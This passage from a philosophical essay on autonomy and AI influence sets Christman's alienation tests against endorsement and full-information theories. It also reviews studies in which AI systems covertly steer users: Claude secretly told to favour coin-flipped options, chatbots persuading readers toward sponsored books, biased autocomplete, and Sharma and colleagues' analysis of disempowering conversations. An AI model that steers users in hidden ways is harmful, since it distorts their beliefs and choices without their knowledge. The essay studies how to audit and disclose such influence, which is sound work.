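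Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well as while the desire was developing. His published reply contains an example that poses a problem for the 1991 account. He writes that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques that his "crotchety old teacher" used. If he had resisted every lesson as a boy, his love of playing would not be autonomous under the 1991 conditions, even if he had played happily for forty years.

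### The revised test

Christman later changed what the person is supposed to assess. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he focuses on the person's attitude to the trait in light of its history, rather than to the history alone. People may think their upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how they turned out. In a contrasting case, a devoted revolutionary is still so committed only because she has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured. If she would disavow her commitment on discovering this, her autonomy is in question.

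*The Politics of Persons* (2009) contains a fuller version, which Quante (2012) quotes in *Autonomous by default*. It applies to a person's basic organizing values and commitments. The person is autonomous with respect to one of these if:

- they have the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive competence to form effective intentions based on it;
- they have a general capacity to reflect on it critically;
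- they would not be alienated from it if they engaged in sustained critical reflection on it, over a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of how it arose; and
- no distorting factors constrain that imagined reflection.

Being alienated from a trait involves both feeling constrained by it, as if by an external force, and judging that it cannot be part of an acceptable story of one's life. An alienated person wants to reject the trait and resist its effects. Someone who concludes in a philosophy seminar that ambition is pointless, but remains as ambitious as ever and is comfortable with that, is not alienated from ambition.

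| | 1991 account | 2009 account |
|---|---|---|
| Whose response counts | The person's at the time of the change | The person's now, after reflecting on the history |
| What they respond to | The process of change | The resulting value, in light of the process |
| What counts against autonomy | Resistance | Alienation |
| What a researcher has to know | Whether the person noticed and resisted, or would have | The history, and how the person would respond to it |
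| The piano player | Not autonomous | Autonomous |

Much of the test is still hypothetical, but it is easier to investigate than the 1991 version. Researchers can tell Finley now how the recommender worked, whereas they can't go back to the week when Finley's taste was forming.

The revised account also deals better with Alice. Christman holds that autonomous people must be able to alter the traits from which they feel alienated, and Alice can't alter her craving. They don't need to be able to alter their other traits, so the devoted father meets this condition. Christman also denies that a capacity for reflection is enough for autonomy, because the unwilling addict may reflect clearly on his life and still be unable to resist his craving.

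### Why not require endorsement

Christman's condition is meant to avoid the choice between acknowledging a trait and approving of it. The clearest example is a trait that someone regrets but regards as their own.

Irene is stingy. She earns a good salary but still winces at restaurant bills, and she knows this is because her parents were often in debt. She would like to be more generous and has apologised to friends for her stinginess. But she also regards it as part of who she is, jokes about it with her brother, and doesn't feel alienated from it.

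Irene and the unwilling addict both acknowledge a trait they don't approve of, her stinginess and his craving. Christman's condition distinguishes between them because only the addict wants to repudiate his. A person can admit that a trait is, "alas, part of my identity" without being alienated from it. Christman thinks some ironic acceptance of our inner tensions is inevitable and perhaps healthy.

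Frankfurt's later idea of acceptance, which can include weary resignation, is similar. Quante complains that Christman contrasts his view with an unfairly strong reading of Frankfurt, in which identification must be wholehearted. Christman differs more clearly from Frankfurt in also considering how Irene would respond to learning the origin of her stinginess. Suppose she discovered that her parents had never been in debt and had invented the story to make their children obedient. If she then felt that her stinginess was their doing and wanted to be rid of it, she would no longer pass Christman's test.

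### How much alienation is too much

Quante argues that the condition is ambiguous because Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of "deep" alienation. If any degree of alienation rules out autonomy, the test is about as demanding as one that requires wholehearted endorsement. If only deep alienation does, the test excludes only people so divided that they can't present "a minimally settled sense" of themselves to others. Quante thinks the second reading is more charitable but makes the condition too weak.

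Bea enjoys her AI companion but wishes she didn't want to talk to it. If only deep alienation undermines autonomy, she is autonomous with respect to a desire she would like to lose. Christman could answer that a firm wish to repudiate the desire is enough to undermine her autonomy here, even if she otherwise copes well. That would distinguish Bea from Irene, as an endorsement test must. But he also describes alienated people as divided and unable to present a settled self, so his words support both readings.

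Quante adds that judging oneself negatively is an exercise of autonomy. A man who examines his gambling and condemns it is using his capacity for critical reflection. If he lacks autonomy, Quante thinks, this must be because he can't stop or because the conflict has damaged his ability to act. Christman can largely agree, since he claims only that the gambling is not autonomous, and the man's condemnation of it can still be autonomous.

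Quante's own proposal is to presume that people are autonomous unless someone has sufficient reason to challenge this in a particular case, because nobody can list every condition that autonomy requires. We already make this presumption about a friend who takes up a new hobby. If an endorsement test adopted it, critics of the recommender would need specific evidence, such as evidence of deception, before they questioned Finley's love of jazz. The proposal sensibly avoids treating everyone as a suspect, but it works less well with hidden influence, because a company that conceals its methods also conceals the evidence that would justify a challenge.

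A review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests another way Christman's account may be too weak. Because the reflection it requires is hypothetical, people who have never asked themselves how to live could count as fully autonomous. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires at least some actual reflection. However, Christman is mainly concerned with autonomy as a political status, and he denies that people grow or do valuable things only through reflection. Requiring actual reflection would also disqualify many ordinary desires, since few people have ever considered why they like the food they grew up with.

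The reviewer's other point is harder to answer. If the reflection never took place, someone else has to estimate how it would have gone, even though Christman insists that people should speak for themselves. An AI company that used this test without consulting its users would have to make that estimate for them. It might correctly predict that they would not feel alienated, but the judgment would still be the company's.

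### When people misread themselves

Christman himself presents much of the case against relying on reflection. People tend to credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. In experiments, they misidentify what they are feeling and what caused it. They also resist information that conflicts with how they see themselves.

He gives an example from Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*. Jude loves his cousin Sue, but he is still married, and he was raised as a Christian to believe he should be faithful. When he reflects on his feelings, he describes them as friendly concern for a relative. His jealousy and his cold sweats at the thought of losing her are better evidence of what he wants. If someone asked Jude whether he felt alienated from his love for Sue, his answer would be misleading.

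Reflecting on a commitment can also damage it. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her marriage. Her husband may be shaken even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever. Reflection can similarly weaken a person's own commitment.

Christman replies that non-alienation doesn't require accurate self-knowledge. He distinguishes between two reasons for letting people speak for themselves. One is that they know their own minds best, which the psychological evidence makes doubtful. The other is that political principles are legitimate only if the people who live under them can accept them from their own point of view. The second reason applies even when people are often wrong about their motives. People also commit themselves to a position by defending it in public, and so partly make it their own.

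This is a good argument for letting Jude vote and speak in a debate about divorce law. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether Jude's love is authentic, because the researcher is using his answer as evidence. The revised test does protect against mistakes about where a desire came from, since the person would reflect on an adequate description of its history. But no description of how Jude met Sue would tell him that he is in love with her.

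### When the full story changes nothing

Some people may have absorbed their values so thoroughly that learning the whole history of those values would not alienate them. Christman raised this problem in 1991 against a similar theory by Robert Young, which holds that people are autonomous if they still identify with a desire after learning how they came to have it. Christman objected that conditioning could be strong enough to make people identify with a desire even after they learn this.

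His own revised test seems open to the same objection. Weimer points out that people's responses to a history depend on their present psychology, which may include values that someone implanted. If we told Mele's Beth what the dean had done, she might be briefly annoyed and then go back to work, because philosophy now matters more to her than how she came to love it.

Feminist philosophers have raised a version of the problem that doesn't involve brainwashers. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) discusses Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and tends not to form interests of her own. She is glad and proud to serve him. Unlike a woman who accepts such a role but keeps wishing for a job, she has no frustrated desire that might lead her to question it. If she learned that her family and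 church had trained her for this role, she might thank them.

Substantive theorists say that something is still wrong with her autonomy, but for different reasons. Paul Benson holds that her subservience is itself a defect in her autonomy, even though nobody forces it on her. Marina Oshana emphasizes people's actual relations with others, so on her view it matters how much power the husband has. Natalie Stoljar argues that only a theory that restricts the content of autonomous preferences can explain why preferences based on oppressive norms are not autonomous. On Knutzen's own account, autonomy is the ability to recognise and respond to what really matters, which presumably includes the wife's interests.

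Christman replies that a theory of autonomy should be neutral about values. He thinks that for any desire, however slavish, we can imagine circumstances in which someone would have good reason to have it and would form it autonomously. One example is the nun who came to value obedience through her own reflection. Christman also worries about the political consequences of denying that such people are autonomous, because we would then have less reason to listen to them. He wants efforts to end oppression to leave room for all voices, "even those who endorse traditional and authoritarian value systems". Knutzen answers that a substantive theory of autonomy need not have illiberal political consequences.

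Neutrality is a good reason not to disqualify the wife just because she values obedience. But it doesn't show that she is autonomous, because on Christman's theory it also matters whether anything distorts her reflection. He describes distorting factors as those that "guarantee that the self-appraisal in question has a particular result". His examples include intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and an education that severely limits people's opportunities to raise questions. If the wife's upbringing left her unable to take any criticism of her role seriously, her lack of alienation would not count toward her autonomy.

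This seems to be Christman's best answer, but it has the same difficulty with ordinary upbringing as Dworkin's procedural independence. If a merely strict upbringing counts as distorting, the test excludes many traditional believers whom Christman wants to include. If only extreme isolation counts, the deferential wife probably passes, and substantive theorists will say the test misses what is wrong in her case.

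### The verdict on Elsa and Finley

Christman's 2009 test depends on how the actual person would respond after reflecting on a desire or value. The person assesses the desire or value itself, but in light of how it arose. They must be competent, reflect at length and on different occasions, know an adequate version of that history, and be free from distorting factors. They don't need to know everything relevant to whether the desire is good for them.

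Elsa's present contentment doesn't show whether she passes, because she doesn't know the full history and the cult's drugs and coercion may still distort her judgment. Suppose she leaves, recovers, and learns exactly what the cult did. She might find that she can no longer hear a saxophone without feeling that the music belongs to the cult, and want to lose her taste for jazz. In that case she fails. But she might instead be furious with the cult and still love jazz, much as the piano player hates his lessons and loves the piano. She then passes if nothing distorts her reflection, though the cult still wronged her. She would probably fail the 1991 test in either case, since with a clear head she would have resisted anyone who tried to drug her into liking music.

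Finley would probably still love jazz after learning about the recommender. But Finley might well disown the late-night watching on learning that the system saved its most tempting clips for moments when Finley was too tired to stop. Although this habit is hardly a basic organizing value, Christman's earlier essay applies the test to traits in general, including addictions.

The platform's commercial motive can matter on Christman's test in a way it doesn't on a bypassing view, because Finley might feel differently about the habit after learning that someone had cultivated it for profit. The result may therefore depend on what Finley hears. A company could truthfully say that it showed Finley clips that similar users had enjoyed, and leave out the timing and the money. Christman requires an adequate description of the history, but he doesn't specify how much of this it has to include.

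## Measuring reactions to how a change came about

Mele and Christman both care about the history of a desire, but their theories require different evidence. On Mele's theory, the researcher has to examine the AI system, because users may not be able to tell whether an influence bypassed their judgment. On Christman's theory, the researcher has to tell users how they were influenced and ask how they feel about the result.

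### Auditing the process

Nobody can observe bypassing directly, but an auditor can look for circumstances that give a person little chance to use their judgment, mostly by checking whether the influence was hidden, false or hard to stop. Whether it was hard to stop matters because even people who assess an influence correctly may be unable to escape it.

| Question | What the auditor examines | What counts against the system |
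|---|---|---|
| Was it hidden? | The system's instructions and goals, and trials that vary them at random | It pushes users in a direction they don't notice |
| Was it false? | Factual claims in the transcripts | Users changed because of false claims |
| Was it hard to stop? | The steps for turning it off, and what happens to users who try | Many users try to stop and fail |

Asking users whether they noticed anything is a poor way to answer the first question. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment in which fifty people with experience in causal inference analysed data with Claude's help. For each decision, Anthropic's researchers flipped a coin to choose an option and secretly told Claude to favour it. If Claude had no influence, participants would have agreed with it about half the time, but they agreed 86 percent of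 the time. In a survey afterwards, 77 percent repeated the reasoning Claude had given them, but only 15 percent mentioned Claude as an influence.

The coin flip makes this a good model for an audit because it let the researchers measure the influence without relying on anyone's awareness of it. It is less clear that Claude bypassed anyone's judgment, since participants heard reasons and could have rejected them. But they mostly accepted whichever side the coin had picked, so their judgment can't have filtered the advice much. Both options may have been reasonable, though, in which case any decent argument might have been enough to persuade them.

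Checking for falsehoods is easier but detects less of the influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, a fifth of which had been randomly designated "sponsored". Of the participants who used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top, 22 percent chose one, compared with 61 percent of those who used a chatbot instructed to persuade them to do so. Outright fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in the chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books than of other books, and an auditor who looked only for lies would have cleared most of these conversations.

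For the third question, Franklin and colleagues mention the existing idea of a "sludge audit". Sludge is design that serves the designer at the user's expense, often by making something slow or needlessly complicated. An auditor could count the steps needed to turn off Finley's recommendations, or read the messages Carl receives when he skips an evening with his AI companion. Mele's theory also requires evidence about the resulting desire, ideally from users who have tried to lose it, since people may quit the app and still be unable to shed the craving.

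The auditor should also check whether users asked for the change. Mele's exception for changes that people arrange themselves could cover an app that uses every trick available to make someone love running, if that person signed up for exactly this.

### What a disclosure has to contain

An audit evaluates a system, but two people who used it may feel differently about what it did to them. Christman's theory supports a disclosure test in which researchers tell people accurately how an influence worked on them, give them time to reflect, and find out whether they are alienated from the result.

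A reasonable standard for an adequate description is that it should include whatever might affect whether the person feels alienated. Finley's would have to cover:

- how Finley's tastes and habits changed, since people often don't notice;
- what the recommender did, including when it showed the most tempting clips;
- what it left out or played down;
- who designed it this way and what they stood to gain;
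- how likely Finley was to have changed anyway.

An explanation of how a system influenced someone can easily leave out what the system played down. The chatbots in the book experiment praised sponsored books, but they also added caveats to the other books or described them perfunctorily. Salvi and colleagues found that the caveats and perfunctory descriptions were the strongest predictors of choosing a sponsored book. A shopper who learned only that the chatbot had promoted certain titles would not know about the tactics that probably mattered most.

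The disclosure should not include new arguments about jazz, because Christman's test concerns only the history of the change. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), researchers used a biased writing assistant to shift participants' opinions of social media. They later invited participants to read an explanation of the experiment and gave them a link to a balanced overview of the pros and cons of social media. If participants had then changed their minds, nobody could have said whether the history or the overview was responsible.

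The wording of the disclosure can also bias people's reactions. Calling the influence "manipulation" encourages them to resent it, so a neutral account of what happened is safer. Researchers can check for this effect by giving randomly chosen groups different wordings. They should also ask more than once, perhaps on the same day and again a week later, because Christman requires sustained reflection under varied conditions.

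Christman's definition of alienation then requires two questions. The first is about feeling: "When you notice this desire, does it feel like something outside you pushing you around?" The second is about judgment: "Can you accept this desire as part of your life, or do you want to be rid of it?" Only people with both reactions count as alienated, because someone who answers yes to the first may just be angry about what they have learned, and someone who rejects the desire only in principle may be as comfortable with it as the philosophy student is with ambition.

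A single agreement rating mixes these reactions. It can also hide objections to particular parts of an influence. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues, then gave them AI-generated versions to edit until these reflected their opinions. Writers preferred the AI version 63 percent of the time, and about half of those times they said it expressed their opinion better. But separate readers thought the AI versions made writers seem more extreme, and most writers said they did not want AI to do this. Asking writers only whether the paragraph reflected their opinion would have recorded an endorsement and missed this objection.

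In a follow-up with 669 writers, some saw a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notice had no reliable effect on how often they preferred the AI version. Perhaps they were willing to seem more extreme if their prose was clearer. But the notice described a general tendency, not what the AI had done to their own paragraph, so it disclosed much less than Christman's test requires.

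### From exposure to alienation

Suppose a consulting firm pays the maker of a career-advice chatbot to have it describe consulting jobs at length and other jobs briefly. Researchers randomly assign 20,000 students to this chatbot or an ordinary one, and ask about their career plans before and after they use it. Every student who has come to want a consulting career then gets an accurate account of how their chatbot worked. A week later, the researchers ask these students the two questions.

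| | Steered chatbot | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Students exposed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Students who came to want a consulting career | 1,800 | 600 |
| Students alienated from that wish after disclosure | 270 | 30 |

The number of students exposed shows only how many the firm had a chance to influence. Most of them never came to want a consulting career.

We can measure how powerful the influence was by subtracting the students who would have changed anyway from the 1,800 who changed. Judging by the ordinary chatbot's figure, about 600 would have changed anyway, so the steering added about 1,200. The researchers can't tell which students those are. The figure doesn't show that anything was wrong with the change either, since good careers advice also changes what students want.

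The 270 alienated students are the evidence that the steering undermined autonomy in Christman's sense. They make up 2.7 percent of the students exposed and 15 percent of those who changed. The ordinary chatbot's rate was 5 percent, so some people feel alienated from a new ambition even when nobody has steered them. If the 600 students who would have changed anyway react at that rate, they account for 30 of the 270, and the other 240 are 20 percent of the 1,200 whom the steering changed. The 20 percent figure is the most informative but also the least certain, because the 600 also learned about the firm's payment and may have reacted to that.

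The firm and a critic could both truthfully report how many users were unhappy with the result, the firm saying fewer than 3 percent and the critic 15 percent. Suppose another 720 students were angry about the payment but still wanted the career. If a survey had measured only whether students approved of the chatbot's methods, there would have been 990 objections, and the damage would have looked much worse than it was on Christman's test.

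The remaining 1,530 students are not alienated, but they pass the test only if nothing distorts their reflection, and the disclosure can't establish that. If the chatbot had also taught them to admire ambition above everything else, the disclosure might not bother them, as it probably wouldn't bother Beth.

### Regret in real conversations

The largest study of this kind of influence in actual use included no disclosure of the influence and no measurements from before it. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic to their values, or their actions are out of line with those values. They define values as deep guiding principles that apply across many situations, not passing preferences.

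They illustrate this with someone who must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort this person's beliefs by persuading them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgment by unconsciously pressuring them into thinking that economic needs should come first. Or it might distort their action by drafting a public comment that doesn't express their view.

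The definition works well as long as the person's deeper values stay the same. But suppose a year of conversations leads them to put economic growth ahead of wildlife in everything. Their support for the development now fits their values. To call it inauthentic, Sharma and colleagues would have to add to the definition, saying either that the earlier values are the ones that count or that the later ones were formed in a bad way.

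Transcripts rarely show what someone's authentic values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. For value judgments, a user who regularly asks whether they are a good person might be a moderate case, and a user who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance might be a severe one. More than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, though this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The screening kept almost 90 percent of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or showed related risk factors, such as a user in crisis.

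Severe potential was rare. It was most common for beliefs, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, and appeared in between 0.01 and 0.1 percent for value judgments and actions. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. For beliefs, these included users acting on false ideas the AI had supported. For value judgments and actions, the main sign was regret. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720), of actions in 0.018 percent (roughly 270), and of value judgments in none.

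Regret is a reasonable marker for actions. Users who wrote "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted were expressing something close to alienation. They already knew Claude had written the message, so they didn't need a disclosure, and often an angry reply or a breakup soon gave them a reason to reconsider.

A change in values usually provides neither of these. Suppose someone asks Claude every week whether their partner is treating them fairly, and gradually adopts Claude's standards for relationships. No single message marks the change, and they judge the outcome by their new standards. If they leave their partner, they may be proud of it. The more completely their values have changed, the less likely they are to express regret.

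A simple calculation shows how little the zero rules out. Let $v$ be the share of conversations in which the AI really distorted a value judgment, and $r$ the chance that such a user expresses regret in the same conversation. Among $N$ conversations, the expected number of detected cases is

$$N \times v \times r.$$

With 1.5 million conversations and no detected cases, we can be about 95 percent confident that $v \times r$ is below 2 in a million, assuming the classifier catches every expression of regret. That allows at most about 30 affected conversations if one in ten affected users expressed regret, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand did. Nobody knows $r$, but there is good reason to think it is very small.

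Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the zero as evidence of absence. Their separate sample of rated conversations apparently included some with actual distortion of value judgments, because they report that users gave these unusually low ratings, as they did conversations involving regretted actions. Conversations with only the potential for distortion received above-average ratings across all the subjects people talked about.

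Companies often use human preferences to train a "preference model", which scores an AI system's possible answers. The researchers tested whether such a model would correct for users' tastes, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't substantially change the share that were disempowering, so a company can't assume that ordinary training on human preferences will remove this kind of influence.

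### What people do when they learn about a nudge

A nudge presents options in a way that influences people's choices without removing any option, such as by setting a default that applies unless they change it. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017) studied defaults in hypothetical advance directives, which tell doctors which treatments someone would want if too ill to say. The researchers told some participants about the defaults before they filled in the form and others afterwards, then let them revise their choices. The defaults still influenced the final choices.

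One of the researchers, David Hagmann, told Carnegie Mellon University that nudges therefore do not work by deceiving people, and that policymakers can use them without ethical concerns if the default is best for the individual. The first claim is plausible, since the review *Nudgeability* suggests that people may read a default as a recommendation from an expert. In one set of experiments it cites, preselected university courses were more popular when students learned that the administration had selected them. People who take a default as advice have little reason to feel alienated when they learn about it.

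But keeping a choice is weak evidence of endorsement, because some participants may not have cared enough about an imaginary form to change it. To apply Christman's test, the researchers would also have had to ask participants whether the choices felt like their own.

Other studies do measure autonomy, but not always in people who have both experienced the influence and understood it, as Christman's test requires. In *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, people who knew about a default nudge but only imagined experiencing it expected to feel less autonomous. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, people who actually experienced one felt as autonomous as everyone else, but this doesn't show how they would feel after a full explanation.

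The book experiment came closer to measuring these reactions. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and between 30 and 39 percent kept it in each condition. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. Among people who had used the search engine, the share keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The share fell by about 5 points in each of the three conditions where the chatbot tried to persuade people.

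Salvi and colleagues conclude that participants largely stood by their choices. This is true of those who had kept their book, though the 5-point fall means that roughly one in seven of them then gave it up. The measure can't detect alienation in the majority who had already taken the dollar. It also misses people who wished they had chosen a different book but still preferred this one to a dollar. Some people may have given up their book out of annoyance at the chatbot, especially since the explanation presented the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation.

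In one of the persuasion conditions, the researchers warned participants in advance and labelled the sponsored books. About 56 percent still chose one, and the later explanation lowered the share who kept their book by the same 5 points. Apparently participants learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. Labelling sponsored suggestions therefore does not give users an adequate history of their choices.

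### Biased writing assistants

A similar influence can affect people's political opinions, which matter more than books. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments on AI autocomplete. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. Some wrote without help, some received suggestions that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

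The suggestions moved people's opinions towards the AI's position by almost half a point on a five-point scale. They also influenced the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggested text. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the same arguments presented as a list. This comparison is useful for an audit because the arguments alone can't explain the difference. Some of the influence may have bypassed people's assessment of the arguments, but people may also have paid less attention to the list.

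According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of participants who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance to measure how each person's views changed. They warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

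These two interventions correspond to Christman's two tests. A warning shows whether people resist an influence once they know to look for it, as in his 1991 account. An explanation afterwards shows how they respond to the result in light of its history, as in his 2009 account. The new opinions appear to pass both tests, but people who fail to resist may be unable to, and an opinion can persist even if its owner would like to be rid of it. The reports describe measuring what participants thought about fracking, but not whether they could accept that opinion as their own. Participants also had only minutes to reflect.

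Other evidence suggests that the timing and detail of disclosures matter. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an AI agent tried to give people a more negative belief about a topic. Participants who saw disclosures of its manipulative tactics during the conversation moved 3.3 points towards the agent's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who saw none. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so it would not have distinguished them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports some success with a warning before the conversation.

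Some participants who saw the disclosures may have dismissed good arguments along with the tricks. But the two groups were otherwise alike, so people who saw no disclosures would probably have resisted most of their shift if they had noticed how the agent was producing it. On Christman's 1991 account, those new beliefs were not autonomous, however confident people felt about them.

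## What a fully informed person would want

On Christman's test, people learn how a desire came about before they respond to it, but they need not learn whether it is good for them. Finley could learn exactly how the recommender system worked and still not know what a year of short nights does to a person's health. Full-information accounts address this by basing the test on what the person would want if fully informed.

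These accounts start from the observation that people often want something only because they are wrong about it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. People can also benefit from things they don't want, as when someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it. In both cases, the desires the person would have with better information seem a better guide to their good than their current desires. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed that people who know two options well are the right judges of which is better.

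### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), begins with the desires a person already has. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" and irrational otherwise. In this therapy, the person confronts the desire with relevant information by "repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time".

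Suppose a woman has disliked dogs ever since one bit her when she was four. The appropriate time is when she feels the aversion, for example when a neighbour's spaniel comes up to her. She then brings to mind, as clearly as she can, that spaniels hardly ever bite and that this one wants a biscuit. Her aversion is irrational if it would fade after enough repetitions, and rational if it would persist however often she did this, perhaps because she can't stand the smell of dogs.

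Brandt relied on the psychology of learning, which holds that people acquire many desires by association and can lose them when the association keeps failing. He expected therapy to weaken desires that depend on false beliefs, that other people instilled artificially, that generalise from untypical examples (like the one bite), or that early deprivation made too strong.

Brandt required people to have only the information that is available and would affect the desire if they thought about it. Available means roughly that the science of the time or publicly accessible evidence supports it. He also excluded influence from the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods, so if the aversion to dogs fades, it has to fade because of the facts about dogs.

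A desire is rational if it would survive the therapy and irrational if it would not, whatever its content. A wish to spend one's life collecting bottle tops could therefore be rational even if a wish to help one's neighbours was not.

### Harsanyi's true preferences

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. John Harsanyi thought this was a mistake in ethics and welfare economics, where the aim is to make people better off. In a 1977 essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, he defined a person's true preferences as those the person would have if they had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last condition deals with people who know the facts and can reason but are drunk, terrified or exhausted.

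In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi later used the term "informed preferences" and gave the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A would work best, but Ron wrongly believes medicine B is better and asks for it. His informed preference is for A, because he would choose it if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi describes informed preferences as a person's actual preferences "freed from the distorting effects of his factual errors".

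Ron wants to get well throughout and is mistaken only about how to do it. Addiction is a harder test because addicts may have their facts right. Harsanyi holds that we can discover an addict's true interests only by finding out the addict's own considered judgment. If a man concludes after careful reflection that he should quit, and seeks medical help, quitting is his informed preference even though he keeps giving in. If he concludes with equal care that he is better off with the drug, Harsanyi accepts that judgment too. Harsanyi makes the same allowance for dying patients who depend on painkillers, and mentions that Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly.

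Harsanyi's verdict on the first man resembles Frankfurt's on the unwilling addict, but for different reasons. Frankfurt gives the desire to stop authority because the addict sides with it, whatever he knows about drugs, while Harsanyi does so because the man arrived at it by considering the relevant facts.

Harsanyi then adds a requirement that has little to do with information. He excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash their hands many times a day. He also excludes preferences that people pretend to have because they seem sophisticated, sometimes until they no longer know what they really prefer. A man who claims to love jazz because his cleverest friends do may already know everything about jazz, so learning more would not expose the pretence. The requirement is sensible, but it is the kind of authenticity condition that theories of autonomy try to explain,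 and Harsanyi explains it only through these two kinds of cases.

### Railton's advisor

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, calls the actual person $A$ and the informed version $A^+$. To get from one to the other, he gives $A$ unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with complete knowledge of $A$'s body, mind, circumstances and history and of the relevant laws of nature. $A^+$ also makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. Railton then considers what $A^+$ would want $A$ to want. Put simply,

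$$X \text{ is good for } A \iff A^+ \text{ would want to want } X \text{ if placed in } A\text{'s situation}.$$

His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas clear fluids would soon make him better and even help with his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus knows all this, and also how unappealing Lonnie would find clear fluids and what would happen if he didn't drink them. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place.

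Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks, not because of this advice. Those same facts explain the advice. He compares this with radioactive decay, where the laws of physics explain why a fully informed person would expect a sample of uranium to decay at a certain rate, but the expectation doesn't explain the decay. So Lonnie has an interest in clear fluids even if nobody ever works out what Lonnie-Plus would say.

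| Version | What changes in the person | What has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Repeated, vivid contact with the available facts | The desires that would survive |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind | The genuine preferences the person would then have |
| Railton | Complete knowledge and unlimited imagination | What the informed self would want the actual self to want |

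Railton explains in a note that Lonnie's good can't be defined more simply as whatever Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because idealizing people changes what they need. $A^+$ already knows everything, so presumably has no desire to learn. If $A$'s good were what $A^+$ wants for itself, learning would never be good for anyone.

A fully informed version of the student who lets Claude write programming assignments would already know how to program, and so would have little reason to take the course. It doesn't follow that the actual student should stop learning. If the informed student imagined being in the actual student's position, with those career plans and that lack of skill, they might well want to keep up the coursework.

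An advisor can also allow for the actual person's weaknesses. Michael Smith later made this point with Watson's losing squash player, who wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. A perfectly calm version of the player would want to walk across the court and shake hands. But he would advise the actual player, who might lose control if he got that close to his opponent, to go straight to the changing room.

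One difficulty with the move to advice is that the actual person must have some way to acquire the desire. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self can't want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, and that whether a desire would be rational for me depends on how I could come to have it. Suppose Lonnie-Plus knows a biochemical fact that makes a revolting local soup the best possible cure. If nobody could get Lonnie to understand this fact or give him good reason to believe it, it is hard to see how he could rationally come to want the soup. Shemmer concludes that the informed self can give only advice whose supporting information it could reliably convey.

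Another difficulty is that the advisor may not want what is good for me. Sobel pointed out in 1994 that a being with unlimited knowledge and imagination might see my life much as I would see my own after severe brain damage, and might think I would be better off dead. Railton's advisor has to imagine being in my place, which gives it a stake in what happens to me, but it could still find my life unbearable.

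### Facts that change a desire without giving a reason

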